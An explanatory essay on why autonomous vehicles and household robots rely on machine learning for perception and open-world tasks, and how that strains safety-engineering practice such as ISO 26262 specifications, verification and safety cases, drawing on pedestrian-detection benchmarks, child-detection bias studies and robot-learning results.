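# Why machine learning is used for perception and open-world tasks in robots and vehicles, and what it costs in safety assurance

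## Robots, vehicles and safety engineering: the basic terms

Autonomous vehicles and mobile robots are machines that move among people with nobody at the controls. The best known are driverless taxis and pavement delivery robots. They rely heavily on machine learning, in which engineers collect examples of a task instead of writing rules for it, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until the model's outputs fit the examples. Safety engineering is the older discipline of keeping trains, aircraft and chemical plants from killing people. Safety engineers start with a specification, a written statement of what a machine has to do, and then check that the machine does it. A complete specification states what a component must do for every input it may receive.

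A driverless taxi is travelling along a city street at dusk when a woman steps into the road from between two parked vans. The taxi has perhaps two seconds to stop.

### From sensor readings to brakes

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, the reliability researchers Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe the steps that a typical self-driving system repeats throughout a journey. The first step is sensing, which uses cameras, radar, a satellite positioning receiver, motion sensors and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a blog post by the driverless-taxi operator Waymo, lidar supplies the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain,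 fog or dust.

Next, localisation works out where the taxi is, usually using a stored map. Perception then turns the sensor readings into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 25 metres ahead, moving left at walking pace". Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Planning generates paths the taxi could take and picks one, in this case a hard stop in its lane. Control converts that path into wheel angle and brake force. As the taxi slows, the cycle repeats with new sensor readings.

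Salako and Muhammad also include a second channel that runs in parallel with the main one. It contains a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks the main channel and can reject its plan. If the monitor rejects the plan, the system switches to a fallback, which is what the vehicle does when it can no longer operate as intended, such as pulling over and stopping.

Machine learning was first used in this chain for perception and has since spread to later stages. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Waymo's early software used many small models, such as one to find pedestrians and another to tell when a light had turned green. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Waymo's current design, which has one large learned component that merges camera, lidar and radar data, and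 another that predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's own path. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, though Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too. Perception, prediction and much of planning are therefore now learned. Control needs learning least because engineers understand the physics of wheels and brakes well.

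Other companies have gone further. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar. Axios points out that the industry standards Waymo wants would favour a firm with its long head start, so he has an interest in the matter. The two sides may also differ less than either suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Waymo's own researchers have built EMMA, a model that plans paths directly from camera data.

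The parts of Waymo's system pass each other long lists of numbers that no engineer can read, but they also produce explicit objects, attributes and road layouts. Waymo gives safety checking as one reason for keeping these. If the taxi fails to stop for the woman, an engineer can look up whether the software had listed her. A pure end-to-end network may have no such list.

### Training and error

To build the taxi's pedestrian detector, engineers collect many street images and pay people to draw a box around every pedestrian. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model's boxes match the ones people drew. A widely used family of detectors called YOLO divides each image into a grid. For each cell, the detector predicts boxes that might contain an object, a confidence score for each box, and the likely type of object. The software then removes duplicate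 boxes.

A model can do well on its training images by learning accidental details of them, so engineers test it on other images. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Its developers followed a published procedure that uses three separate datasets. They trained the model on development data and assessed it during development on internal test data. The third dataset, the verification data, must not influence the training.

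The error rate is the share of cases that the model gets wrong. It combines two kinds of mistake with very different consequences. A false negative means the detector reports nothing when the woman is in the road. If the road is clear but the taxi brakes for a shadow, that is a false positive, and the car behind may hit the taxi. Engineers can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. If they raise the confidence score that a box needs before the software acts on it, the taxi brakes for fewer shadows but misses more people.

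Salako and Muhammad give a worked example, with invented data, of a monitor that either allows a plan or intervenes. In one entry, the vehicle is travelling at 14.8 metres per second towards an object 22.4 metres away, and the monitor intervenes although the plan was safe. This is a false positive. In another, the distance is 20.9 metres and the monitor allows a plan it should have stopped, which is a false negative. They suppose that the monitor makes two errors of each kind in 50,000 such decisions under one set of driving conditions. Its overall error rate is then 0.008 per cent, but if only 100 of the decisions called for an intervention, it missed 2 per cent of those.

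Even counting errors is difficult. When the taxi brakes and nobody is hurt, analysts cannot tell from the log alone whether braking was necessary, because it changed what happened next. They have to simulate what would have happened without braking, so the label "false positive" is only as reliable as the simulation.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, add three cautions about learned components in cars. A measured error rate is an estimate, and the rate in service may differ from it. Training data cover only some of the situations a vehicle can meet, and tend to contain few dangerous ones because those are rare. Retraining a model, even on the same data, can produce a different result, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

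An error rate also means little without the conditions under which it was measured. Engineers describe these using the operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to operate. The taxi's domain might be mapped city streets at up to 50 kilometres an hour, by day or night, without snow. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies and found that they use the domain to decide what data to collect. If the detector does badly at night, they find more night images. The interviewees also need the vehicle to detect when it has left its domain, for instance because it has started to snow, and they considered this a hard problem.

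### How safety engineers work

The main safety standard for the electronics and software in road vehicles is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011. It adapts IEC 61508, an older standard for industry generally. Engineers following ISO 26262 start by identifying hazards, which are potential sources of harm to people. For the taxi, one hazard is failing to brake for a pedestrian in its path.

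The engineers then rate the risk on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal), exposure from E0 (the situation almost never arises) to E4 (it arises in most driving), and controllability from C0 (easily controlled) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The combination gives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary volume of the current edition, defines four levels, from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent. Failing to detect a pedestrian in a city rates S3 because the pedestrian may well die, E4 because pedestrians are everywhere, and C3 because the taxi has no driver who could step in. Only this combination yields ASIL D. Each step down on any scale lowers the level by one, so the same hazard on roads where pedestrians are rare (E2) would be rated ASIL B. Below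 A is QM, for "quality management", where the standard adds no safety measures beyond the ordinary care of a competent manufacturer.

The level determines how much work follows. Salay and colleagues give software error handling as an example. At ASIL C the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, meaning the system keeps running with reduced functions when part of it fails. At ASIL D it also highly recommends an independent second channel running in parallel.

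The engineers derive a safety goal from each hazard, here "do not hit pedestrians", and every requirement derived from the goal inherits its ASIL. They arrange this work in the shape of a V. On the left arm, they first turn the goal into a requirement on the whole taxi, for example to begin braking within half a second of a person entering its path. They then divide this into requirements on the parts. Perception must report the person within a fifth of a second, and the brake controller must build up pressure in the time that remains. Each part then gets a detailed design, and programmers write the code at the bottom of the V. Each design step has to satisfy the step above it. One engineer whom Habibullah and colleagues interviewed starts from a target of no more than one collision in a billion hours and splits it among smaller and smaller pieces of the system. On the right arm, the engineers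 test each unit against its design, then the assembled parts against the architecture, and finally the taxi against the requirements at the top.

The tests on the right arm are mostly verification, which means checking that a component meets its specification. Validation means checking that the system does what is needed in real use. Suppose the requirement says that the taxi must brake for people who are walking, and the taxi passes verification because it does so in every test. Then a child crosses on a scooter, faster than anyone walks, and the taxi brakes too late. Validation is meant to catch this kind of problem, which no test against the requirement would have revealed because the requirement itself was wrong. Borg and colleagues describe a similar division in ISO 21448, a companion standard, where engineers use verification to deal with hazardous scenarios they already know about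 and validation to look for unknown ones.

Engineers also distinguish faults from failures. A fault is an abnormal condition that can lead to a failure, and a failure is the loss of an intended behaviour. A loose connector behind the taxi's camera is a fault. If vibration breaks the contact and the images stop, the camera has failed. The taxi may still brake in time because it still has lidar and radar. Much of conventional safety design involves containing a fault before it affects the brakes.

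Reliability is how consistently something performs its function, whereas safety is freedom from unreasonable risk of harm. A taxi that often fails to start at the depot is unreliable, but that doesn't make it unsafe. A taxi that brakes too late for scooters is unsafe, even if it runs as specified for ten years without a part breaking. ISO 26262 addresses hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, so it largely doesn't cover the second taxi's defect, which is a functional insufficiency, meaning a shortcoming in a function that works as built.

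Engineers finish by assembling a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a learned component, this is a substantial document. The procedure that Borg and colleagues followed for SMIRK produces 34 items of evidence on requirements, data, training, testing and installation in the vehicle. Their safety case was large even though they kept the operational design domain as small as they could. They also found that simulated images were particularly limited as negative examples, meaning examples of things that are not pedestrians.

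### Where the method meets the learned component

The V model works only if there is something to check against at every level. Salay and colleagues, building on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, point out that ISO 26262 assumes a full specification for each component, so that an engineer can trace its behaviour up through the design to the hazards. A pedestrian detector satisfies this assumption for the first few steps, since "identify pedestrians" is a sound requirement that follows directly from the hazard. The next step down would need a rule for which patterns of pixels are pedestrians, which nobody can write.

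Engineers have a training set instead of a complete specification. The set is incomplete because it holds only a sample of the possible inputs. Training doesn't count as verification either, because the algorithm fits the model to those same examples. Salay and colleagues concluded that programmers should write conventional code wherever a function can be fully specified, and that the standard should accept partial specifications for perception instead of requiring complete ones. They advised against encouraging end-to-end systems, which lack the stable components that the V-model depends on. Several developers have since built their businesses on such systems.

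Practitioners report the same difficulty but respond to it differently. The engineer with the billion-hour target still breaks requirements down in the traditional way. Another interviewee in Habibullah and colleagues' study rejected the approach because "it will be impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". That interviewee's team would start with rough requirements and learn from road tests how the vehicle should behave, so the requirements would change along with the vehicle they are used to judge. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) reports, from 16 experts consulted in 2025, that written requirements stop matching what the software does as developers retrain models and change sensors, and that new versions arrive faster than teams can verify them. Both studies are small and draw heavily on Swedish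 industry, so they cannot establish how common the problem is.

A test engineer can report how often the taxi's detector missed people in the available images. But no document specifies in terms of pixels what the detector must recognise in a new image, such as one of a woman between two vans at dusk, so verification in the strict sense has nothing to compare the detector's output with.

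## Recognising objects: a task that rules cannot fully specify

Two papers argue that engineers can't write the missing specification, however hard they try. If they could, they would be able to program the detector in the ordinary way. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012) is by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, engineers at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car-parts supplier Bosch. Five years later, Salay and colleagues took up their argument and gave it a basis in psychology.

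### The argument

Salay and colleagues argue that a vehicle moving among people must act on the categories people use, such as "pedestrian". In their view, no list of conditions fits every member of such a category and nothing else, but a programmer writing conventional code needs such a list to test against. People seem to learn categories partly from examples, however, and a learning algorithm can use examples too. Salay and colleagues therefore suggest that perception "may be inherently unspecifiable" and may require machine learning. Their evidence about categories is a 2006 review by Rouder and Ratcliff, which compares the theory that people sort things by rules with the theory that they compare them with remembered examples.

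Spanfelner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without drawing on psychology. They examine the models engineers use to turn a safety goal into a technical requirement. For anti-lock brakes, the model comes from physics and is complete enough to yield a full specification. For an airbag, the model equates an accident with a certain acceleration, which is too simple. In 2009, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a case in which a pothole had jolted a car hard enough to set off the airbag. Still, the airbag model exists before design work starts, so engineers can estimate where it will fail, and the range of ambiguous jolts is small.

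Nobody can write a model that describes all existing objects and their classes, so engineers working on object recognition choose some distinguishing features, collect samples and generalise from them. Spanfelner and colleagues call the result "underspecified". They think nobody can judge the effect of its gaps in advance, even in theory, and that better sensors will reduce the problem but not remove it.

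Salay and colleagues' argument depends on human concepts having no exact definition. Spanfelner and colleagues' argument would hold even if every concept had one, because it depends on objects having too many possible appearances for rules to cover.

### Stopping for things without naming them

A machine doesn't always need to know what an object is. Safety scanners on factory vehicles, for example, use a laser to detect that something solid is two metres ahead, and the vehicle stops whatever it is. This may be enough if the machine moves slowly and stopping for every object is acceptable.

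Spanfelner and colleagues describe an emergency brake that should act only when a collision with another vehicle has become unavoidable. If the system relies on physical limits alone, it can establish this only a few hundred milliseconds before impact, because until then one of the vehicles could still get out of the way. At 50 kilometres an hour, that is too late to stop, because a car travels about 4 metres in 300 milliseconds and needs about 12 metres to stop even if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. To brake earlier, the system needs assumptions about reaction times, tyres and the behaviour of other road users.

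The right assumption about an object's behaviour depends on what the object is. If the taxi's lidar detects something solid and about as tall as a person between the two parked vans, the taxi can drive past if it is a bin, but should slow down if it is a woman facing the road, even before she moves. The lidar measures the object's position and size, but the planner also needs its category to predict that it may step out.

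Whether an object is solid is also a poor guide to whether it is dangerous to hit. The radar in Spanfelner and colleagues' example can't measure height, so it may mistake a drinks can or a manhole cover for a car and trigger the brake. Another sensor might fix that mistake, but Spanfelner and colleagues point to the dummy cars that engineers use in testing, which look like real cars to the sensor and do no damage in a collision.

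The claim that the machine needs human categories is therefore sound for a taxi at city speeds but weaker for a delivery robot at walking pace. Some factory machines need them too. The machinery standard IEC 61496-4-2, for example, covers vision-based devices that recognise people near production equipment. Spanfelner and colleagues considered using the standard's methods for cars but judged that they could not apply them directly.

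### Definitions and partial rules

The Cambridge Dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person who is walking, especially where vehicles go. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, compares this definition with what researchers label as pedestrians. In some datasets, the label covers riders and people standing still. In the Caltech pedestrian benchmark, a set of video filmed from a car in Los Angeles, it covers someone sitting down and someone walking in an enclosed corridor above the street. The dictionary definition doesn't work as a safety rule either, because a woman who stops in the road to pick up her phone is no longer walking, but a vehicle must still brake for her.

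Yet people agree closely about particular images. For *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), Zhang, Benenson and colleagues asked experts to mark the pedestrians in Caltech's test images, shown in random order and without the surrounding video. Two people independently marked the same subset, about a tenth of the images, and their results differed by a single box. However, the benchmark makes agreement easier by leaving out doubtful cases. *In Teacher We Trust* (2016) describes the standard scoring, which excludes anything labelled "person?". When Zhang and colleagues later corrected the labels, they told annotators to mark posters, statues and unclear areas as regions to ignore.

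A committee could settle most borderline cases by deciding, for example, that the taxi must brake for any human being outside a vehicle, including people in wheelchairs but not statues. The programmer would then have an exact definition but still no way to test whether a grid of pixel values shows a human being, because those values change with clothing, posture, light, distance and anything blocking the view. The vagueness of human concepts is therefore the lesser obstacle, and Spanfelner and colleagues' version of the argument is stronger.

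Conventional programs do not always need complete conditions. The airbag controller works with an incomplete rule, and manufacturers accept its occasional mistakes. Incomplete rules can also help with perception. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall. Engineers could use this rule to discard pedestrian detections above that height, build it into training, or try to prove that the trained model satisfies it.

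This rule can remove some false positives, such as a lamp post that the detector has taken for a person. It cannot recover the woman whom the detector has missed. It also needs a good distance measurement, because a tall object far away can span the same number of pixels as a short one nearby. The rule will also delete a correct detection if a street performer on stilts walks into the road.

### Using people as the standard

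Since people can recognise objects they can't define, engineers can use human performance as the requirement. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's judgement, it shouldn't affect the software's either.

To turn this into something a computer can check, they had to find out how much change people tolerate. They altered photographs of cars and other things from ImageNet, a large research collection, in eight ways, including frost, blur, brightness and random noise. They then measured all the alterations on one scale of visual change, based on visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of perceived image quality that equals 1 for an undamaged picture. The visual change is 1 − VIF, or zero if people can't see the alteration or if it improves the picture.

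About 2,000 people, recruited online, saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and labelled each one "car" or "not car". Five people judged each version of a picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. Hu and colleagues sorted the answers by visual change and used a statistical test to find the point where people became less accurate than they had been on the originals. This point was 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random shifts in colour.

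These thresholds give two requirements. First, the software must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals, up to the threshold (for frost, a visual change of 0.84). Second, its answers must stay the same after the change about as often as they do when the change is tiny. Engineers can check the second requirement on unlabelled images because they don't need to know the right answers.

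Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. However, a classifier could fail even if it lost little accuracy. Under random noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 99.5 to 99.1 per cent. To pass, given the sampling error reported for this test, it would have had to score about one percentage point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, which is impossible for a model that already classifies 99.5 per cent of the clean ones correctly. The shortfalls were larger on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, blurry images, where one model lost eight percentage points when the contrast changed.

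The accuracy requirement is relative, so a bad model can meet it. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network passes even though it gets only one picture in three right both before and after the brightness changes. Engineers would have to set a minimum accuracy separately. The thresholds also apply only to the type of images that produced them. On CIFAR-10, for example, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The experiment used still pictures and a single yes-or-no question, so it didn't test whether software can locate a car or follow its movement. All eight alterations change the picture but not the object, so the requirement doesn't cover unusual objects, such as a person crouching in a costume.

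The method is also limited by human eyesight, because it sets no requirement for the software where people fail to recognise an object at a glance. A taxi with lidar ought to do better than a person at dusk, but an engineer would need another source for that requirement.

### Hand-designed and learned detectors

The Caltech pedestrian benchmark provides more than ten years of experimental results on whether examples can supply what rules leave out. It contains about 350,000 boxes drawn around some 2,300 different pedestrians. Researchers report a detector's miss rate, the share of pedestrians it fails to find, averaged over settings that produce between one false positive per hundred images and one per image. The usual test counts only people at least 50 pixels tall and not heavily hidden.

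All the leading detectors used machine learning, so the benchmark compares partly learned detectors with almost entirely learned ones. In the older detectors, engineers designed the features, such as the direction of edges and the colours in each patch of the image, and a learning algorithm combined them into a large set of small decision trees. Deep networks, which have many layers of adjustable numbers, learn the features as well.

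Hand-designed features improved pedestrian detection considerably. Zhang and colleagues list five detectors of one family, in which better filters over the same basic features cut the miss rate from 44.2 to 18.5 per cent. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (2014) compared more than 40 methods, and the lowest miss rate in its list was 22.49 per cent. But when detectors were set to find about 95 per cent of pedestrians, the best of them still made ten times as many errors as the human experts in Zhang and colleagues' study.

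*From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020) attributes the next large drop in miss rate to two deep detectors, DeepParts and CompACT-Deep. The network in *Pedestrian Detection with Autoregressive Network Phases* (2018) reached a miss rate of 6.45 per cent on the original labels, about a third of the best hand-designed result. On Zhang and colleagues' corrected labels its miss rate was 4.36 per cent, so some of its apparent errors were labelling mistakes. *PedHunter* (2019) reported 2.31 per cent on corrected labels, and the 2020 survey describes the benchmark as close to saturated.

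The comparison between 18.5 and 6.45 per cent is reasonably fair because both detectors were trained on the same denser sampling of the Caltech video. But deep detectors often start from a network already trained on other image collections, so part of their advantage may come from the extra examples.

A low score on this benchmark also leaves out many of the people a car has to detect. *Too Far to See?* (2017) reported a miss rate of only 1.88 per cent for nearby pedestrians, but most people in the Caltech video are distant, and they largely determine the result when researchers count everyone. Recent work concentrates on such cases. According to *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), a review of detectors for surveillance cameras, the reported gains of YOLO26, the latest YOLO generation, are mainly on small objects and crowded scenes.

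The Caltech results support the claim that learning from examples can succeed where hand-designed features failed, but they don't show that a learned detector behaves sensibly on inputs its examples left out. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a few points that lie close to a straight line but come from a sine wave. A line fitted to these points is accurate at every sample but inaccurate further along, and adjusting its slope or height won't fix this.

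### When the examples replace the specification

The training samples are the only detailed specification for a learned detector. Spanfelner and colleagues point out that any software that handles those samples correctly is therefore correct as far as the software design is concerned. If the training images contain nobody in a wheelchair and the taxi fails to brake for a wheelchair user, the programmers may have made no mistake. Tests of individual parts won't reveal the problem, because they can only show that each artificial neuron calculates correctly.

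Zhang and colleagues found a likely case of this problem when they examined 148 pedestrians missed by the best hand-designed detector of the time. The missed people included cyclists and people seen from the side. Zhang and colleagues hypothesised that the detector missed them because most people in the training data walk along the pavement, parallel to the car, so the camera sees them from the front or back. The woman stepping out between the vans is side-on to the camera, like anyone crossing the road. Zhang and colleagues suggested adding images of such cases to the training data.

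Newer detectors still have this weakness. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested five specialised pedestrian detectors and three versions of the more recent YOLOv12 on European street images. The detectors were worse at detecting people seen from the side and people with parallel legs or straight elbows.

The best-documented gap is between adults and children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight deep-learning detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. Two annotators independently labelled the age and sex of the pedestrians, again including only people at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden. On average, the detectors missed 43.89 per cent of the children and 23.75 per cent of the adults. Every detector did worse on children, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32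 combinations of detector and dataset.

These averages combine strong and weak detectors, but the strong ones also missed more children than adults. Cascade RCNN, which had the lowest miss rate for adults, missed 5.12 per cent of adults and 26.57 per cent of children, about five times the rate. At night the eight detectors missed 63.20 per cent of children on average, but this figure is less certain because the published percentages imply that only about 71 children appeared in the night-time images. Differences by sex and skin tone were small overall, at 1.19 and 0.44 percentage points respectively, but at night the detectors missed 36.57 per cent of women and 33.20 per cent of men.

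An overall miss rate would hide almost all of this difference between children and adults, because only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels, about 3 per cent, were children. If the detectors had found children as reliably as adults, the overall rate would have fallen from about 24.3 to 23.75 per cent. A developer who watched only that rate would see little reason to improve the detection of children, and one who wanted to lower it quickly would work on adults.

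Whether missing data cause the gap is less clear. Li and colleagues favour the explanation that children are smaller and so fill fewer pixels. Zhang and colleagues' work on the older detector supports this. Small pedestrians were often blurred or badly exposed, but neither blur nor low contrast was associated with low detection scores, so they concluded that the lack of pixels was the real difficulty. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), an earlier audit, also found clearly worse results for children. According to Li and colleagues, it focused on detectors with hand-designed features, so the gap isn't limited to deep networks.

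To separate the two causes, someone would have to compare children with adults who fill the same number of pixels. The distinction matters because more images of children would fix a shortage of examples, whereas a shortage of pixels calls for a better camera or another sensor. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a set of road images from infrared cameras, takes 50 metres as the distance at which a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour must detect a pedestrian. At that distance, a child one metre tall is 16.5 pixels high on one of the dataset's two sensors and 23.3 on the other. Both figures are far below the 50-pixel minimum in Li and colleagues' test, so the miss rates in that test describe easier cases than this one.

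Li and colleagues' results don't directly show how often a driverless taxi would miss a child. The detectors they tested worked on single camera images, while a driverless taxi combines many successive images with lidar and radar. They didn't test any company's complete system. The detectors are also several years old, but *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* cites two studies, from 2025 and 2026, as confirmation that children remain harder to detect than adults.

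Images with the labels developers need to check their own detectors are scarce. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a project to give slower pedestrians more time at traffic lights, looked for street images with labels for children, elderly people and wheelchair users. Caltech and two other widely used datasets had none of these labels, and it found only one public dataset that covered all three groups. With the more common datasets, an engineer can measure how often a detector misses pedestrians in general, but not how often it misses wheelchair users.

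## Unstructured environments: why behaviour is learned from data

A household robot that has recognised a towel still has to pick it up, and a towel can lie on the floor in more ways than any programmer could list. Engineers can avoid much of this problem by controlling the robot's surroundings, as they usually do in factories.

### Controlled and uncontrolled surroundings

A structured environment is a place that people have arranged so that a machine encounters only what its designers planned for. In a typical robot cell in a car factory, a fence keeps people out, and a switch stops the robot if someone opens the gate. A clamp holds each door panel in the same position, so the robot can repeat one programmed path without having to recognise the panel. An unstructured environment is one that nobody has arranged for the machine, such as a home, a street or a bin of jumbled parts. Many workplaces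 fall in between. A bin of identical bolts, for example, is more structured than a bin of returned parcels.

In unstructured environments, robots meet objects their designers had never seen, such as a drawer with an unfamiliar kind of handle. They also meet physics that nobody has modelled. Engineers have good equations for a rigid steel part in a rigid gripper, but a towel changes shape as the robot lifts it, and a greasy plate can slip out of a grip that would hold a clean one, even if the robot has recognised the plate correctly.

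The last difficulty is events that nobody thought to list in advance. Waymo (2024) described a collision in Phoenix in December 2023, when one of its cars hit an improperly towed pickup truck that faced backwards and stayed at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. Pickups and tow trucks are both common, but few people would think to include this combination in a list of test cases.

Engineering the environment is often the safer answer to all three. A fence protects people even if the robot's software is wrong. If engineers also know which parts will arrive and where they will lie, they can write a complete specification and verify the robot against it in the usual way. A factory can easily justify the expense because one clamp serves thousands of identical panels. A home has only one or two of most things, and few families would rebuild their kitchen to suit a robot. Fencing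 people off from city streets, as railways do from their tracks, would be expensive and would also prevent taxis from stopping where their passengers are standing.

Developers who can't change an environment can still limit when and where their machine operates in it by narrowing the operational design domain. Within that domain, the machine must cope with surroundings the developers haven't seen.

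### Grasping unfamiliar objects

Picking up objects was an early success for learning. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) notes that systems built for one basic skill, such as grasping, had already worked in a wide range of new places. The systems it cites include Dex-Net 2.0 (Mahler, Liang and colleagues, 2017).

Mahler and colleagues generated 6.7 million training examples by computer from three-dimensional models of objects. Each example combined a depth image of an object on a table, a possible grasp, and a calculated score for how reliably the grasp would hold. The calculation allowed for uncertainty about friction and the exact positions of the object and gripper, so a grasp scored well only if it would hold despite small errors. A neural network then learned to predict the score from the depth image alone. To pick up an object, the software considered many possible grasps,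 and the robot carried out one with a high predicted score.

On a real robot, this worked in 93 per cent of attempts on eight known objects with deliberately awkward shapes. With 40 unfamiliar household objects, the network classified 69 grasps as robust, and 68 of them succeeded. This 99 per cent success rate leaves out every grasp the network did not classify as robust, so it cannot be compared directly with the rate for known objects. A robot emptying a bin would have to attempt those grasps too. The objects also lay on the table one at a time, which is easier than picking from a cluttered bin.

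Dex-Net still relied on equations, because its training scores came from a model of rigid objects and friction. Engineers have no comparably simple way to score how well a robot makes a bed. Black and colleagues report that later systems that learned whole tasks could also work in new places, but the tasks typically took less than a minute and success rates were often low.

### Household tasks in new homes

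Black and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence wanted a robot that could clean a kitchen or bedroom it had never seen. Their model, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. It controls a wheeled robot with four cameras, two arms with grippers, and a torso that moves up and down.

The model works in two steps. Given an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink", it first produces a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate". It then produces target positions and speeds for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels, at a rate of 50 a second. If *o* stands for the camera images and joint positions, *ℓ* for the instruction, *s* for the subtask and *a* for the movements, the probability that the model assigns to a subtask and a set of movements is

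P(*a*, *s* | *o*, *ℓ*) = P(*a* | *o*, *s*) × P(*s* | *o*, *ℓ*).

The term for the movements doesn't include the original instruction *ℓ*, so if the model chooses the wrong subtask, the second step can't compare it with the person's request.

People demonstrated tasks with the robots to create the training examples. Training adjusts the model to make the demonstrated movements as probable as possible, given the images and the instruction. Nobody has to write down the stiffness of a towel or the friction of a wet plate, because the demonstrations contain movements that worked on real towels and plates. This is the main reason for learning behaviour from data when the physics is hard to model.

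But demonstrations are expensive. Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of them from mobile robots in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from other sources, including robot arms fixed in place in many other homes, robots in laboratories, and captioned images and questions about pictures from the web.

To test whether variety helped, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They kept the number of different training samples the same, so that any improvement would come from more locations rather than more data. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 other locations did about as well on these tasks as a version trained on data from the test homes themselves.

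A separate experiment tested unfamiliar objects. In kitchens that were absent from training, the robot faced five objects and had to move a named one into a drawer or sink. The familiar types of object included scissors and bowls, and the unfamiliar ones included a funnel and a pair of safety goggles. Physical Intelligence published the success rates for the full model and for versions trained without some of the data:

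| Training data | Success with familiar types of object | Success with unfamiliar types of object |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in homes | 57% | 31% |

The two columns used different items, and only the familiar ones included the sink task, so the top row doesn't show that unfamiliar objects are easier. Within each column, removing the web data made almost no difference for familiar objects such as scissors and bowls, but lowered the success rate for unfamiliar objects by 20 percentage points. A model that has seen pictures of safety goggles can apparently use that knowledge to pick them up, even without any robot demonstrations of the task.

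For the longer cleaning tasks, the published scores measure progress rather than complete success. In the dishes task, the robot earns one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for putting it in the sink, so a robot that picks up all four and drops them on the floor still scores 50 per cent. The robot loses no points for breaking something or bumping into someone. Black and colleagues usually ran ten trials per task, and they excluded trials they had cancelled because of robot failures, time limits or other causes. Ten trials can show that a robot is able to do a task, but they are too few to show that it does so dependably, since even ten perfect runs would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

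Black and colleagues report that unfamiliar drawer handles remained difficult for the robot and that some cabinets were physically hard for it to open. Sometimes its own arm hid the spill the robot was supposed to wipe. In other runs it opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. These failures would not be very dangerous with a light arm in an empty kitchen, but the robot had no collision detection, and simple controllers carried out whatever movements the model output. The study showed that learned behaviour can transfer to new homes, but it didn't test whether that behaviour is safe around toddlers.

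### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a component was trained on and those it receives in use, either in kind or in how often each kind occurs. A new kitchen or a new robot body can cause this shift. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a later model, π0.7, that folded T-shirts on an industrial two-armed robot although nobody had collected folding data for that robot. Physical Intelligence reported a success rate of 80 per cent.

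A component's error rate can change when the mix of situations shifts, even if the component stays the same. Suppose a robot fails in 1 per cent of familiar situations and 20 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If 1 per cent of the test situations are unfamiliar, the measured failure rate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20, or about 1.2 per cent. If 10 per cent of the situations in homes are unfamiliar, the rate there is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 per cent. The measured rate, though accurate for the test situations, is less than half the rate in homes.

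A robot can also cause a shift through its own mistakes. If it knocks a plate to the edge of the counter, it faces a scene that its human demonstrators would probably have avoided. In the final phase of training, Black and colleagues used only robot episodes that had succeeded within a set length, so that phase probably included few examples of recovering from a bad mistake.

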